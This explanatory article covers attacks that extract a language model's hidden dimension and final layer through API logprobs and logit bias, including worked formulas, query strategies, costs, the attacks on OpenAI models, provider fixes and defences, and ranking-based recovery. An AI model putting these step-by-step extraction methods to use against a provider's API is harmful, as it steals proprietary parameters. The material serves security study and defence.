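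Normalisation layers also add a small constant, ε, to avoid dividing by zero. This leaves the vectors slightly inside the sphere, and for small models the fitting method of Carlini and colleagues sometimes returned a surface that wasn't an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that can return only ellipsoids. On a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64, it accurately recovered the ellipsoid's rotation, stretch and centre, though ε made the estimated stretch slightly too small. The effect of ε shrinks in larger models, so it is a minor obstacle compared with the cost. Because the ellipsoid is so hard to recover, Finlayson and colleagues also proposed using it to verify which model had produced an output.

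### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

An attacker can also tell from the logits which kind of normalisation a model uses, without fitting an ellipsoid. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, so they always add up to zero, which removes one dimension. With three entries, for instance, RMSNorm can produce any point on a sphere, while LayerNorm can produce only those on a ring around it.

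The basic attack usually counts h dimensions for a model with LayerNorm, not h − 1, because these models add a learned bias after normalising. When h is 3, for example, the normalised vectors lie on a flat ring around the origin, which spans two dimensions. The bias moves the ring out of its plane, so it spans three. Carlini and colleagues cancel the bias by subtracting one output from all the others and then count again. The count falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm.

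With fewer than 32 bits of precision, the test worked only after the researchers subtracted the average output instead of a single output and computed that average at low precision. It then gave the right answer for GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA and two OpenAI models. The researchers were concerned that a model combining RMSNorm with biases might cause a wrong result, so they tried the test on Gopher-7B, which has that unusual design, and the count did not fall.

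### The model's image

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness at the same time. They call the subspace that contains all of a model's outputs the model's "image". W and W·G span the same subspace, so anyone with access to the outputs can recover the image completely without knowing the matrix G.

They confirmed the drop in singular values on Pythia models with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024, and each time it came exactly at the model's hidden dimension. But they were mainly interested in what customers could do with the image. For example, the logits of h suitable tokens determine all the others, which makes further outputs cheaper to collect. In the toy model, A and B are enough, because C is always their sum and D their difference.

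The image also shows whether some tokens can never have the highest logit. In the toy model, A's logit is always the average of C's and D's, so it can never exceed both. The same relationship holds in the recovered rows, where (3.63, 0.89) is halfway between (6.40, −0.28) and (0.87, 2.06), apart from rounding. A customer could look for such tokens in a commercial model and use them to provoke unexpected behaviour.

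### Detecting updates

The image changes when the final layer changes, so customers can use it to check whether a provider has updated a model without saying so. Suppose the toy model now gives the logits 2, 1, 3 and 1 for some prompt. C is still A plus B and D is A minus B, so the output lies in the old image. If C's logit were 3.5 instead, customers could tell that the final layer had changed.

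Finlayson and colleagues tested how sensitive this is using copies of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model saved at different stages of training. They took a single output from the copy saved at step 120,000 and measured how well combinations of each copy's outputs could reproduce it. Only the step-120,000 copy's outputs could, which distinguished it from the copies saved just before and after it and from other Pythia models. The test doesn't require knowing the prompt, but it needs logits or logprobs for the full vocabulary.

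A change in the outputs for a fixed prompt can then give a customer some idea of what the provider did.

| Logits | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the final layer alone |
| Changed | Changed by a low-rank matrix | A LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that one could recognise a LoRA update by comparing outputs from before and after it, but they left an efficient algorithm to future work. The second row also needs care because they found that OpenAI's API returned slightly different outputs when they repeated a query, perhaps because different machines ran the model. A small change in the logits therefore does not by itself prove an update.

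The same comparison could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's licence, even if the company adds a hidden prompt. Two different models are very unlikely to share an image by chance. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that the company is using a different model, because slight fine-tuning could change the image.

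## Rebuilding hidden logits through production APIs

An attacker needs a logit for every token in the vocabulary to recover the final layer, and more than h logits per prompt just to measure the hidden dimension h. No production API returned that many logits. In early 2024, OpenAI's API gave logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, while GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000.

The API also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Customers used it to block unwanted words or steer the model's text. One request could change up to 300 tokens, each by −100 to 100. A large enough bias would push almost any token into the top five, where the customer could read its logprob. Carlini and colleagues (2024) and Finlayson and colleagues independently used such biases to rebuild the full list of logits.

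### The top token as a reference

The API returned logprobs instead of logits, which complicated the attack. With logits, the attacker could simply have added a bias B to five tokens, read their logits, subtracted B and moved on to the next five. But a logprob is a logit minus the logarithm of a total over the whole vocabulary, and the bias changes that total by an unknown amount.

The solution is to bias only four tokens and leave the fifth place for R, the token that was most likely without any bias. Write z for a token's original logit, y for the logprob that the API returns after the bias, and S for the new total. For a biased token i and the unbiased token R,

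y_i = z_i + B − ln S

y_R = z_R − ln S.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes S, which gives

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

(The formula printed by Carlini and colleagues has the sign of B reversed.)

Suppose a toy model with a vocabulary of nine tokens gets the prompt "The capital of France is". Its top token is "Paris", with a logit of 6. The attacker adds 10 to the logits of four other tokens and gets five logprobs back.

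| Token | Hidden logit | Bias | Returned logprob | y_i − y_R − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 3 | 10 | −0.420 | −3 |
| the | 2 | 10 | −1.420 | −4 |
| a | 1 | 10 | −2.420 | −5 |
| fish | −1 | 10 | −4.420 | −7 |
| Paris | 6 | 0 | −7.420 | Reference |

The last column gives each token's distance below "Paris", and these distances match the hidden logits exactly. The attacker still doesn't know that the logit of "Paris" is 6, but adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the attacker can set the logit of "Paris" to zero. A second query covers the other four tokens in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, the same procedure takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. The attacker repeats it for enough prompts and then applies the singular value decomposition to the results, as if the API had returned the logits directly.

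A bias of at most 100 cannot raise a token to the top if its logit is more than 100 below the highest one. This hardly mattered, because Carlini and colleagues found no such tokens for most models with the prompts they used.

### Getting more from each query

The reference token takes up one of the five places, but both groups found a way to free that place for another token. Probabilities add up to 1, so an attacker who biases five tokens can calculate the total probability of all the others. None of those other tokens is biased, so their total can replace the reference token.

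In practice, the remainder is too small to measure well. If the attacker in the example also adds 10 to the logit of "London", which was originally 4, the five biased tokens take 99.98% of the probability, and the calculation depends on the remaining 0.02%. With a bias of 40, the remainder is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and 64-bit arithmetic can't distinguish the sum of the five probabilities from 1. A smaller bias avoids this but may fail to lift all five tokens into the top five. Carlini and colleagues sometimes had to change the bias and query again, so this method, which should have been faster, needed more queries than the reference method.

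Carlini and colleagues saved more queries by covering several prompts with each one. OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for the prompt's tokens, so a single long prompt would have given results for each of its prefixes. OpenAI removed that option in 2023, but the team got a similar effect by forcing the model to write a text they had chosen.

The attacker gives a token x a bias large enough that the model generates it at every step, and gives four other tokens a smaller bias that puts them in the top five but never first. The API returns five logprobs at each step. Each step counts as a new prompt, the original prompt followed by one more x than before. The token x now serves as the reference, so the attacker subtracts the difference between the two biases instead of B.

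Generating several tokens per query reduces both the number of queries needed per logit, which providers limit, and the number of tokens, which they charge for. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead to every query. With one prompt token and one generated token, the attacker paid for nine tokens to learn four logits, or 2.25 tokens per logit. If the model generated ten tokens instead, the attacker paid for 18 and learned 40 logits, or 0.45 tokens per logit.

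### One logprob, or none

Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks for much more restrictive APIs. One such API returns only the top token's logprob and lets the customer set each token's bias to either 0 or −1. These biases can't bring an unlikely token to the top. But lowering the logit of any token other than the top one makes the top token slightly more likely, by an amount that depends on how likely the lowered token was.

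If y is the top token's logprob without a bias and y′ is its logprob after the attacker lowers token t by 1, the original probability of t is

p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e).

In the toy model with the tokens "cat", "dog" and "fish", the logprob of "cat" is −0.349. Lowering the logit of "dog" by 1 raises the logprob of "cat" to −0.170. The formula then gives 0.164 / 0.632, or 0.259, as the probability of "dog". Carlini and colleagues call this result a logprob in their main text, but the attacker still has to take its logarithm to get one.

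The attack needs one query per token, plus one without a bias, but it can be imprecise. If a token has a probability of one in a million, lowering its logit changes the top token's logprob by only 0.0000006, and rounding errors can be larger than that.

An attacker can also do without logprobs. Morris and others described the basic method in *Language Model Inversion* (2023), where they used next-token probabilities to reconstruct a service's hidden prompts. The attacker sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so that the API always returns the token with the highest logit. The smallest bias that makes the API return another token instead equals the gap between the two tokens' logits.

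For example, suppose the logit for "fish" is 3 below the logit for "cat". The attacker adds a bias of 50 to "fish", and the model outputs "fish". It also outputs "fish" with biases of 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125, but it outputs "cat" with 1.5625 and then 2.34. After these seven queries, the attacker knows that the gap is between 2.34 and 3.125, and each further query halves that interval. The searches for different tokens are independent, so the attacker can run them all at once.

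Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by biasing many tokens in the same request. Suppose the attacker raises the logit of "dog" by 2 and that of "fish" by 2.5, leaves "cat" unchanged, and the API returns "dog". Then the original logit of "dog" is at most 2 below that of "cat" and at least 0.5 above that of "fish". With 300 biased tokens, each answer gives about 300 such inequalities. The attacker combines them to narrow the range of possible values for every logit and uses these ranges to choose the next biases.

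If the attacker places each token at the middle of its range, the tokens with the widest ranges win too often, and the answers become predictable. The best version, which Carlini and colleagues call "one-of-n", therefore sets the biases so that every token has a roughly equal chance of winning.

They measured how many bits of the recovered logits agreed with the true ones, and how many queries each logit took.

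| Attack | Logprobs returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens and a reference | Top five | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five tokens, no reference | Top five | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of 0 or −1 | Top one | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, middle of each range | None | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, equal chances (one-of-n) | None | 18.0 | 3.7 |

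Twenty-three bits correspond to about seven decimal digits, and 18 bits to more than five. The best attack without logprobs therefore lost some precision, and it took about 15 times as many queries as the reference method. The extra queries would have cost more, but an attacker with a few thousand dollars could have paid for them when targeting a small model.

No cleverer choice of biases could have improved the last attack very much. Its API returns only the name of one token. If the attacker can bias 300 tokens, an answer distinguishes about 300 possibilities and carries at most log₂ 300, or 8.2, bits of information. To find a logit somewhere in a range of 100 with an error of at most ε, the attacker needs log₂(100/ε) bits. Dividing one by the other gives a minimum of

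0.81 + 0.12 · log₂(1/ε)

queries per logit. For 18 bits of precision this comes to about 3.0, and the attack used 3.7.

The bound assumes that the logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Carlini and colleagues call this unrealistic, since most logits probably cluster together, and an attacker who allowed for the clustering might do better. The logits of a language model aren't independent either, since its logit vectors span only h dimensions.

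### From one prompt to a whole layer

Measuring a hidden dimension of h = 4,096 takes the logits of slightly more than 4,096 tokens for each of slightly more than 4,096 prompts, or about 16.8 million logits. At four logits per call, the attacker needs about 4.2 million calls, or fewer if the model generates several tokens per call.

Recovering the layer itself takes the same number of prompts, but each prompt requires a logit for every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this means about 410 million logits and 102 million calls, roughly 24 times as many.

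These figures assume that the API always gives the same answer to the same query. OpenAI's API did not, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different machines. An attacker who combined answers from different copies would get a list of logits that no single copy had produced.

To tell the copies apart, Finlayson and colleagues left the two most likely tokens unbiased. Suppose one copy gives "Paris" and "London" logits of 6 and 4, and another gives them 6 and 4.001. The gap between their logprobs is 2 in the first copy and 1.999 in the second. Biasing other tokens shifts both logprobs equally, so the gap still identifies the copy that answered. The attacker can then sort the answers by copy and keep querying until one list is complete. The two unbiased tokens leave only three places for biased ones, and the attacker has to wait for the right copy to answer.

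Finlayson and colleagues estimated the costs for a model similar to gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The last column gives the price of enough full outputs to determine the subspace in which all the model's outputs lie.

| Method | Calls per full output | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Five logits per call | 20,000 | $410 |
| Four logits per call, with a reference | 25,000 | $512 |
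| Three logits per call, with four copies answering | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Binary search without logprobs | 800,000 | $16,384 |

The cost estimate for binary search is probably too low. It is based on eight queries per token, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the initial range of 100 and the desired error of 0.000001. Binary search halves the range with each query, so the base-2 logarithm applies, which gives about 27 queries. At the same price per call, this would cost about $54,000. The one-of-n search, which Finlayson and colleagues did not include, would cost about $7,600 for slightly lower precision.

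Once an attacker has collected those outputs, each further output takes far fewer API calls, because the logits of 4,096 suitable tokens determine the other 96,000 or so. At five logits per call, an output takes about 800 calls instead of 20,000. For the smallest Pythia model that Finlayson and colleagues considered, with 70 million parameters, the number of calls fell by a factor of about 100.

This shortcut can't reduce the price of the first 4,096 outputs, because it depends on them. But customers could share those outputs, so only one customer would have to pay for them. The shortcut would help anyone who needs many full outputs, for example to train a copy of the model or to reconstruct hidden prompts.

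### The attacks on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues had found the basic method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of production language models. Google's PaLM-2 API was also vulnerable, but they attacked only five OpenAI models, the only production models for which they could get permission in advance. They used the reference method and made the model generate several tokens per query, since this attack was the most precise and needed the fewest queries.

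| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Error in the final layer | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

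OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were exactly right. Outsiders had previously estimated the sizes of OpenAI's models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose sizes were public, which is much weaker evidence. The sizes of ada, babbage and babbage-002 had never been confirmed, and OpenAI allowed Carlini and colleagues to publish them because it was retiring the models. It asked them to keep the two gpt-3.5-turbo figures secret.

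Only the layers of ada and babbage count as recovered. Carlini and colleagues write that both attacks worked on all five models, but their results table lists the layer attack on the other three as not implemented, to protect the weights. The costs for those three are estimates based on the models' sizes.

After the same alignment used for the open models, the errors in the two recovered layers are about as large as those for the two GPT-2 models. The attack therefore lost little accuracy by rebuilding the logits through the API.

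The attacks were cheap because each query used very few tokens and the older models had low token prices. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives prices of $0.40 per million tokens for ada and $0.50 for babbage. At those rates, $4 buys 10 million ada tokens and $12 buys 24 million babbage tokens. Recovering ada's layer took fewer than 20 million queries, and recovering babbage's took fewer than 40 million. Carlini and colleagues estimated that each gpt-3.5-turbo model would take fewer than 400 million queries.

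The researchers deleted the data from the attacks afterwards. They had already deleted the logprobs from the gpt-3.5-turbo models when they developed their test for the type of normalisation, so they could run it on ada and babbage but not on the larger models.

### An outside estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues attacked gpt-3.5-turbo and published their findings without confirmation from OpenAI. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125 of the model, using their method for inconsistent answers. They estimated that such an attack would cost under $1,000. The singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, whereas a clean measurement would have shown the drop at the hidden dimension.

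They nevertheless estimated the hidden dimension at about 4,096. Errors in the collected outputs, from their own code or OpenAI's API, would add directions that the model does not use. If 504 of the outputs were corrupted, for example, a model with 4,096 dimensions would appear to have 4,600. They also argued that model designers traditionally choose powers of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measured value.

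The first argument is sound, and it makes 4,650 a reasonable upper limit. The second is weak because hidden dimensions need not be powers of two. The hidden dimension of babbage-002 is 1,536, and two of the LLaMA models use 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement itself doesn't support 4,096 over, say, 4,608. Even if OpenAI released the confirmed figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, it might not settle the question, because that was a different version of the model.

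Finlayson and colleagues then guessed how many parameters gpt-3.5-turbo has. Most known transformers with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion, so they thought the model probably used about that many for each token. The total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. This guess depends on the uncertain figure of 4,096 and on the assumption that OpenAI gave the model ordinary proportions, so it is much less reliable than the measured upper limit.

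Nobody can repeat these experiments on the original models through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI shut down ada and babbage on 4 January 2024. It scheduled the shutdown of babbage-002 and the two gpt-3.5-turbo models that Carlini and colleagues attacked for 28 September 2026, and that of the version Finlayson and colleagues measured for 23 October. By November, OpenAI had removed them all from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The reference method would not work on their successors either, because OpenAI changed its API in 2024 so that a logit bias no longer affects the logprobs it returns.

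## Why providers restricted logit and log-probability access

The cheap way to rebuild a model's logits relied on both the logprobs in the API's response and the logit bias in the request. In early 2024, OpenAI and Google stopped customers from using the two together. Both companies have since withdrawn logprobs from many of their newer models, for reasons that are much less clear.

### From disclosure to repair

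In 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt along with the answer, though they could still use each one separately. Carlini and colleagues later cited this as a precedent for the fix they proposed.

Carlini and colleagues had a working version of their attack in November 2023, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers released their paper on 11 March. They note that Anthropic's API was never vulnerable to this attack because it had never offered a logit bias.

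OpenAI kept both logit bias and logprobs, but stopped applying the bias to the logprobs it returned. Customers could therefore no longer use the bias to choose which tokens appeared in the list of top logprobs. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer noticed that since 3 March the bias had affected which token the model picked but not the reported logprobs. A customer in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to 4 March and added that the API now gave logprobs for the top 20 tokens instead of the top five.

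The toy model has logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "fish". An attacker adds 6 to the logit of "fish", and the API returns the two highest logprobs. Before the change, these would have been −0.066 for "fish" and −3.066 for "cat". Subtracting the bias of 6 from their difference of 3 gives −3, the true gap between the two logits. After the change, the model still outputs "fish", but the API returns the unbiased logprobs, which are −0.349 for "cat" and −1.349 for "dog".

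This repair could have left a loophole, because the API also reports a logprob for each token the model writes. If it had reported true values, such as −3.349 for "fish", an attacker could have read any token's logprob by forcing the model to write that token. According to a commenter in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI closes this loophole by masking the probability of any chosen token outside the top 20.

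However, the bias still affects which token the model outputs, so an attacker can use the searches that need no logprobs. The best of these takes about 15 times as many queries per logit.

Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency and considered it weak protection, because anyone who already knows the model's image can get further outputs with far fewer queries. But that saving doesn't help an attacker who only wants the final layer, since most of the queries go into finding the image.

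The repair also made the API less useful to honest customers. The customer who noticed the change on 3 March had been adding 100 to the logits of a few tokens so that the returned logprobs covered only those tokens. This is a convenient way to restrict a language model to fixed answers and get the probability of each. It now works only if all the answers are already among the most likely tokens.

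### Other defences and their costs

Removing logit bias would have been a more thorough defense. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to recover full outputs from an API without it. But developers use logit bias to restrict a model to permitted words, and some use it to imitate fine-tuning by shifting output probabilities without changing the weights.

Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing the bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not produce. This would preserve some of those uses, and they write that it would still prevent the attack, but whether it does depends on how the provider implements it. Suppose an attacker blocks "cat" in the toy model and the API returns logprobs calculated over the remaining tokens. "Dog" now has a probability of 0.881. The attacker knows from an earlier query that "cat" had 0.705, which left 0.295 for all the other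 tokens. Multiplying 0.881 by 0.295 gives the original probability of "dog", about 0.26. The attacker could then block "dog" as well to recover the next token's probability, and continue this way through the vocabulary. A block-list is therefore safe only if it is much shorter than the hidden dimension or if the API calculates the logprobs before applying it.

A provider could also refuse any request that combines a logit bias with logprobs. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would make their attack about ten times as expensive. The fix OpenAI adopted has much the same effect but still lets customers use both features in one request.

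Rate limits would restrict how many logits an attacker can learn for each prompt. Measuring a hidden dimension of h takes more than h of them. If the API returns five logprobs per query and the provider allows 200 biased queries per prompt, the attacker gets at most 1,000 logits, too few to measure any hidden dimension of 1,000 or more. (Carlini and colleagues write that such a limit conceals dimensions up to a chosen size, but it conceals those from that size upwards.)

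The provider can't base the limit on the model's real hidden dimension, because customers could then infer it from the limit. The provider would also have to keep a record of which prompts people had sent. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, and to prevent this the provider would have to pool all its customers' queries, which raises privacy concerns. The provider could instead look for suspicious patterns of queries, but researchers have often found ways around earlier detectors of this kind.

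More simply, providers can cap logprob requests. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Gemini customer reported reaching a daily maximum after three calls. A cap that low would stop any of these attacks, but the customer called the feature unusable. Google's error message didn't include a reason for the cap.

Noise in the logits protects the final layer better than it protects the hidden dimension, as Khilar's toy model showed. But an attacker can repeat each query 100 times and average the answers, which reduces independent noise to a tenth of its size. The provider could prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same prompt. Either way, enough noise to stop the attack might make the model less useful to everyone else.

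Researchers have also considered watermarks, as in the 2026 paper *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*. One common kind uses a secret rule, based on the preceding text, to choose some tokens and slightly raise their scores. Someone who knows the rule can then recognise the model's writing. These changes would look like noise to an attacker rebuilding logits, but they have to be small to keep the text natural, and they offer no protection if the API calculates its logprobs before adding them. A watermark is better suited to showing that someone has trained a copy on a model's text than to hiding the model's parameters.

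Providers can also make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, by adding extra columns to its final layer at right angles to the existing ones. For each query, they appended random numbers to the hidden vector to match the new columns. They kept the new weights small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged but large enough to look like real dimensions. The model then appeared to have a hidden dimension of 1,024.

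An attacker who suspected this could send the same prompt twice. The real part of the output would be the same both times, apart from rounding, so any other difference would come from the 256 false columns. Enough of these differences would span all the false dimensions, which the attacker could then remove. The provider could prevent this too, by calculating the extra numbers from the prompt instead of drawing new ones for each query.

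All of these measures leave the underlying weakness in place, because the hidden vector is still much shorter than the list of logits. Carlini and colleagues describe an output layer that would avoid this weakness by expanding the hidden vector to more entries than the vocabulary has tokens, then applying a nonlinear function before calculating the logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000, its last matrix alone would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary final layer with h = 4,096.

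Finlayson and colleagues mention other architectures that avoid the bottleneck and still perform well. These architectures would also solve some other problems with large vocabularies, but the provider would have to train a new model, which is far more work than OpenAI's change to the API.

### What the providers return in late 2026

OpenAI's API reference still documents both features. According to its *Create chat completion* page, customers can set a logit bias from −100 to 100 and request up to 20 logprobs at each position. But support differs by model, and an OpenAI help article limits logit bias to "supported Chat Completions models" without naming them.

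A GPT-6 model can return logprobs only with reasoning effort set to "none", a setting in which it writes no hidden text before answering. OpenAI offers this setting on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Sol.

Logprob support was inconsistent across the earlier GPT-5 models. According to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the original GPT-5 returned no logprobs, and neither had any of OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview. The company then apparently allowed them again when reasoning was off. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers got logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. Requests for two or more alternative tokens caused server errors on all of these except GPT-5.1. One customer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still saw the error on GPT-5.4-mini. This looks more like a fault than a policy, because the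 API has a separate error message for models that don't support the feature.

Google has changed its policy more than once. Early Gemini customers who requested logprobs hit the daily cap or got an error because the model didn't support them. In July 2025 Google officially introduced the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, with up to 20 alternatives per token (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Customers could then get logprobs from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, until the requests suddenly began to fail. One customer wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning logprobs too.

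That last failure may have been temporary. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt found that the newer models returned no logprobs but that Gemini 2.5 Flash still did, and asked Google whether this was a bug. Someone who appears to be a Google employee replied that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a customer also noticed that Google's newer API had no settings for logprobs.

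Anthropic lets developers send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this service ignores any request for logprobs or a logit bias and always leaves the logprob field in its replies empty.

| Model | Logprobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Provider's guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" | Provider's guide |
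| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes with reasoning off, but with some errors | Customers' tests |
| GPT-5 | No | Customers' reports |
| Gemini 3 series | No | Answer on the provider's forum |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 alternatives | Provider's announcement; customers' reports conflict |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-format service | No | Provider's documentation |

These frequent changes help explain why researchers contradict one another. One paper from October 2025 called OpenAI the only major provider that offered logprobs, although Google had announced its own feature three months earlier. Another, from April 2026, listed 20 logprobs for Gemini and none for GPT-5. That was right for Gemini 2.5 and the original GPT-5, but it could easily have misled readers about their successors.

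### Documented reasons and likely ones

Carlini and colleagues state that OpenAI and Google made the 2024 changes to their APIs in response to the attack. The researchers were in a good position to know, because most of them worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and they had discussed the problem with both companies.

The later removals are harder to explain. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 lists the settings developers should remove but gives no reason, and neither does the answer on Google's forum that confirmed its decision. Preventing parameter recovery is a poor explanation for OpenAI's current rule. GPT-6.1 Terra presumably uses the same final layer whether or not it reasons, so OpenAI would have to withhold logprobs in both modes to protect that layer.

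Preventing distillation is a more plausible reason. Logprobs show how strongly the original model preferred one token to another, so a copy can learn more from them than from the text alone. Finlayson and colleagues mentioned distillation in 2024 as a possible reason why APIs did not return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, along with the size and cost of such responses. A company might particularly want to prevent distillation of its best reasoning models. However, logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens reveal much less than a full list, and it isn't clear how much a distiller would gain from them.

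Providers may also want to protect hidden prompts, instructions that a developer adds without showing the user, because next-token probabilities can reveal them. Finlayson and colleagues thought such leaks would do little harm, because developers already knew that hidden prompts could leak and shouldn't contain secrets.

For reasoning models, product design alone could explain why providers withhold logprobs. Such a model often reaches an answer in its hidden text before it writes the visible response. The answer's tokens may then have probabilities close to 1 even if the hidden text went back and forth at length, so their logprobs could mislead a customer who treats them as a measure of confidence. The hidden text also varies between requests, so each query might produce a different hidden vector, which would make it hard for an attacker to rebuild a full list of logits from many queries.

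Restrictions on other settings can have several explanations too. Carlini and colleagues warned that letting users set the temperature freely could also leak logits. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's OpenAI-format service rejects any temperature below 1, which rules out the usual search for logits at temperature zero. But Anthropic warns that text generated at a non-default temperature might not carry its watermark, and protecting the watermark would be enough to justify the restriction.

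### The case for keeping logprobs

Google itself gave many of the practical reasons for offering logprobs when it introduced the feature. In an example by Dong, Gemini classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." It answers "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214 (a probability of 97.9%), while "Positive" gets 0.8% and "Negative" 0.4%. A developer could accept only answers with a probability above 90% and send the rest to a person, or flag cases where the top two answers have similar probabilities.

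Dong also used logprobs to check answers based on retrieved documents. The average logprob was highest when the model had been given relevant documents. The demonstration used a made-up knowledge base and three scenarios, so it doesn't establish how reliable the method is in general, and a model can be confident but wrong. Customers nevertheless depend on logprobs to estimate confidence in answers. One company's developer wrote on OpenAI's forum that the company had to stop using them for this when it switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

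Finlayson and colleagues argued that customers also need access so they can hold providers accountable, for instance by checking a model's image for unannounced updates. They said the leak could be considered a feature and saw no need for providers to change their APIs.

They also thought the harm was small. A competitor who learns a model's hidden dimension still lacks the training data, the human feedback and many of the engineering decisions behind the model. In their view, the most dangerous consequence was that people trying to copy a model could get full outputs more cheaply, by a factor of about 25 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

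Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning one layer and left open whether such attacks are any more dangerous than distillation. But they worried about what might follow, since nobody had previously extracted any precise information from a deployed transformer. A stolen layer might make other attacks easier, and a provider can't take back weights that an attacker has recovered. The researchers wanted companies to design APIs with security in mind, but doubted that providers could hide logit information completely in the long run, because customers want it and attackers may infer it by other means.

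Protecting the model conflicts more with auditing than with confidence estimates. Confidence estimates need only the logprobs of a few likely tokens, which OpenAI continued to provide after its 2024 fix. Withdrawing them now would take a useful tool from customers and add little protection for the final layer, so a provider would need another reason to do it, such as preventing distillation. Auditors who check a model's image need thousands of logits per output, and the same data reveals the model's hidden dimension. A provider could limit that access to a few trusted auditors, but other customers would then have to trust the auditors' findings.

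## What restricted outputs still reveal

An API that hides every logprob may still reveal the order in which a model ranks its tokens. Some APIs could return the ranking directly, and others expose it by letting customers ban tokens. A customer can request the most likely token, ban it, and repeat the request to get the second most likely token, and so on through the vocabulary. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson and colleagues showed that enough full rankings reveal a model's hidden dimension and an approximate version of its final layer. Researchers had previously assumed that such attacks needed logprobs.

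### Recovering a layer from the order of its tokens

If "cat" and "kitten" have similar rows in the final layer W, their logits rise and fall together across prompts, and so do their places in the ranking. If two rows point in opposite directions, one token moves up when the other moves down. A single ranking doesn't include the sizes of the logits, but thousands of rankings show how strongly each pair of tokens moves together.

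Statisticians call the correlation between two sets of ranks Spearman's correlation, ρ_S, and the ordinary correlation between the underlying values Pearson's, ρ. When the values follow a joint Gaussian distribution, a classical formula connects the two:

ρ = 2 sin(πρ_S / 6).

A rank correlation of 0.5, for example, implies that the logits have a correlation of 0.518. The attacker converts the rank correlations for all pairs of tokens and puts the results in a square table. Like the logits, this table has only h independent dimensions, and they span the same subspace as the columns of W. The attacker therefore learns W up to an unknown h × h matrix, as in the attack that uses logits.

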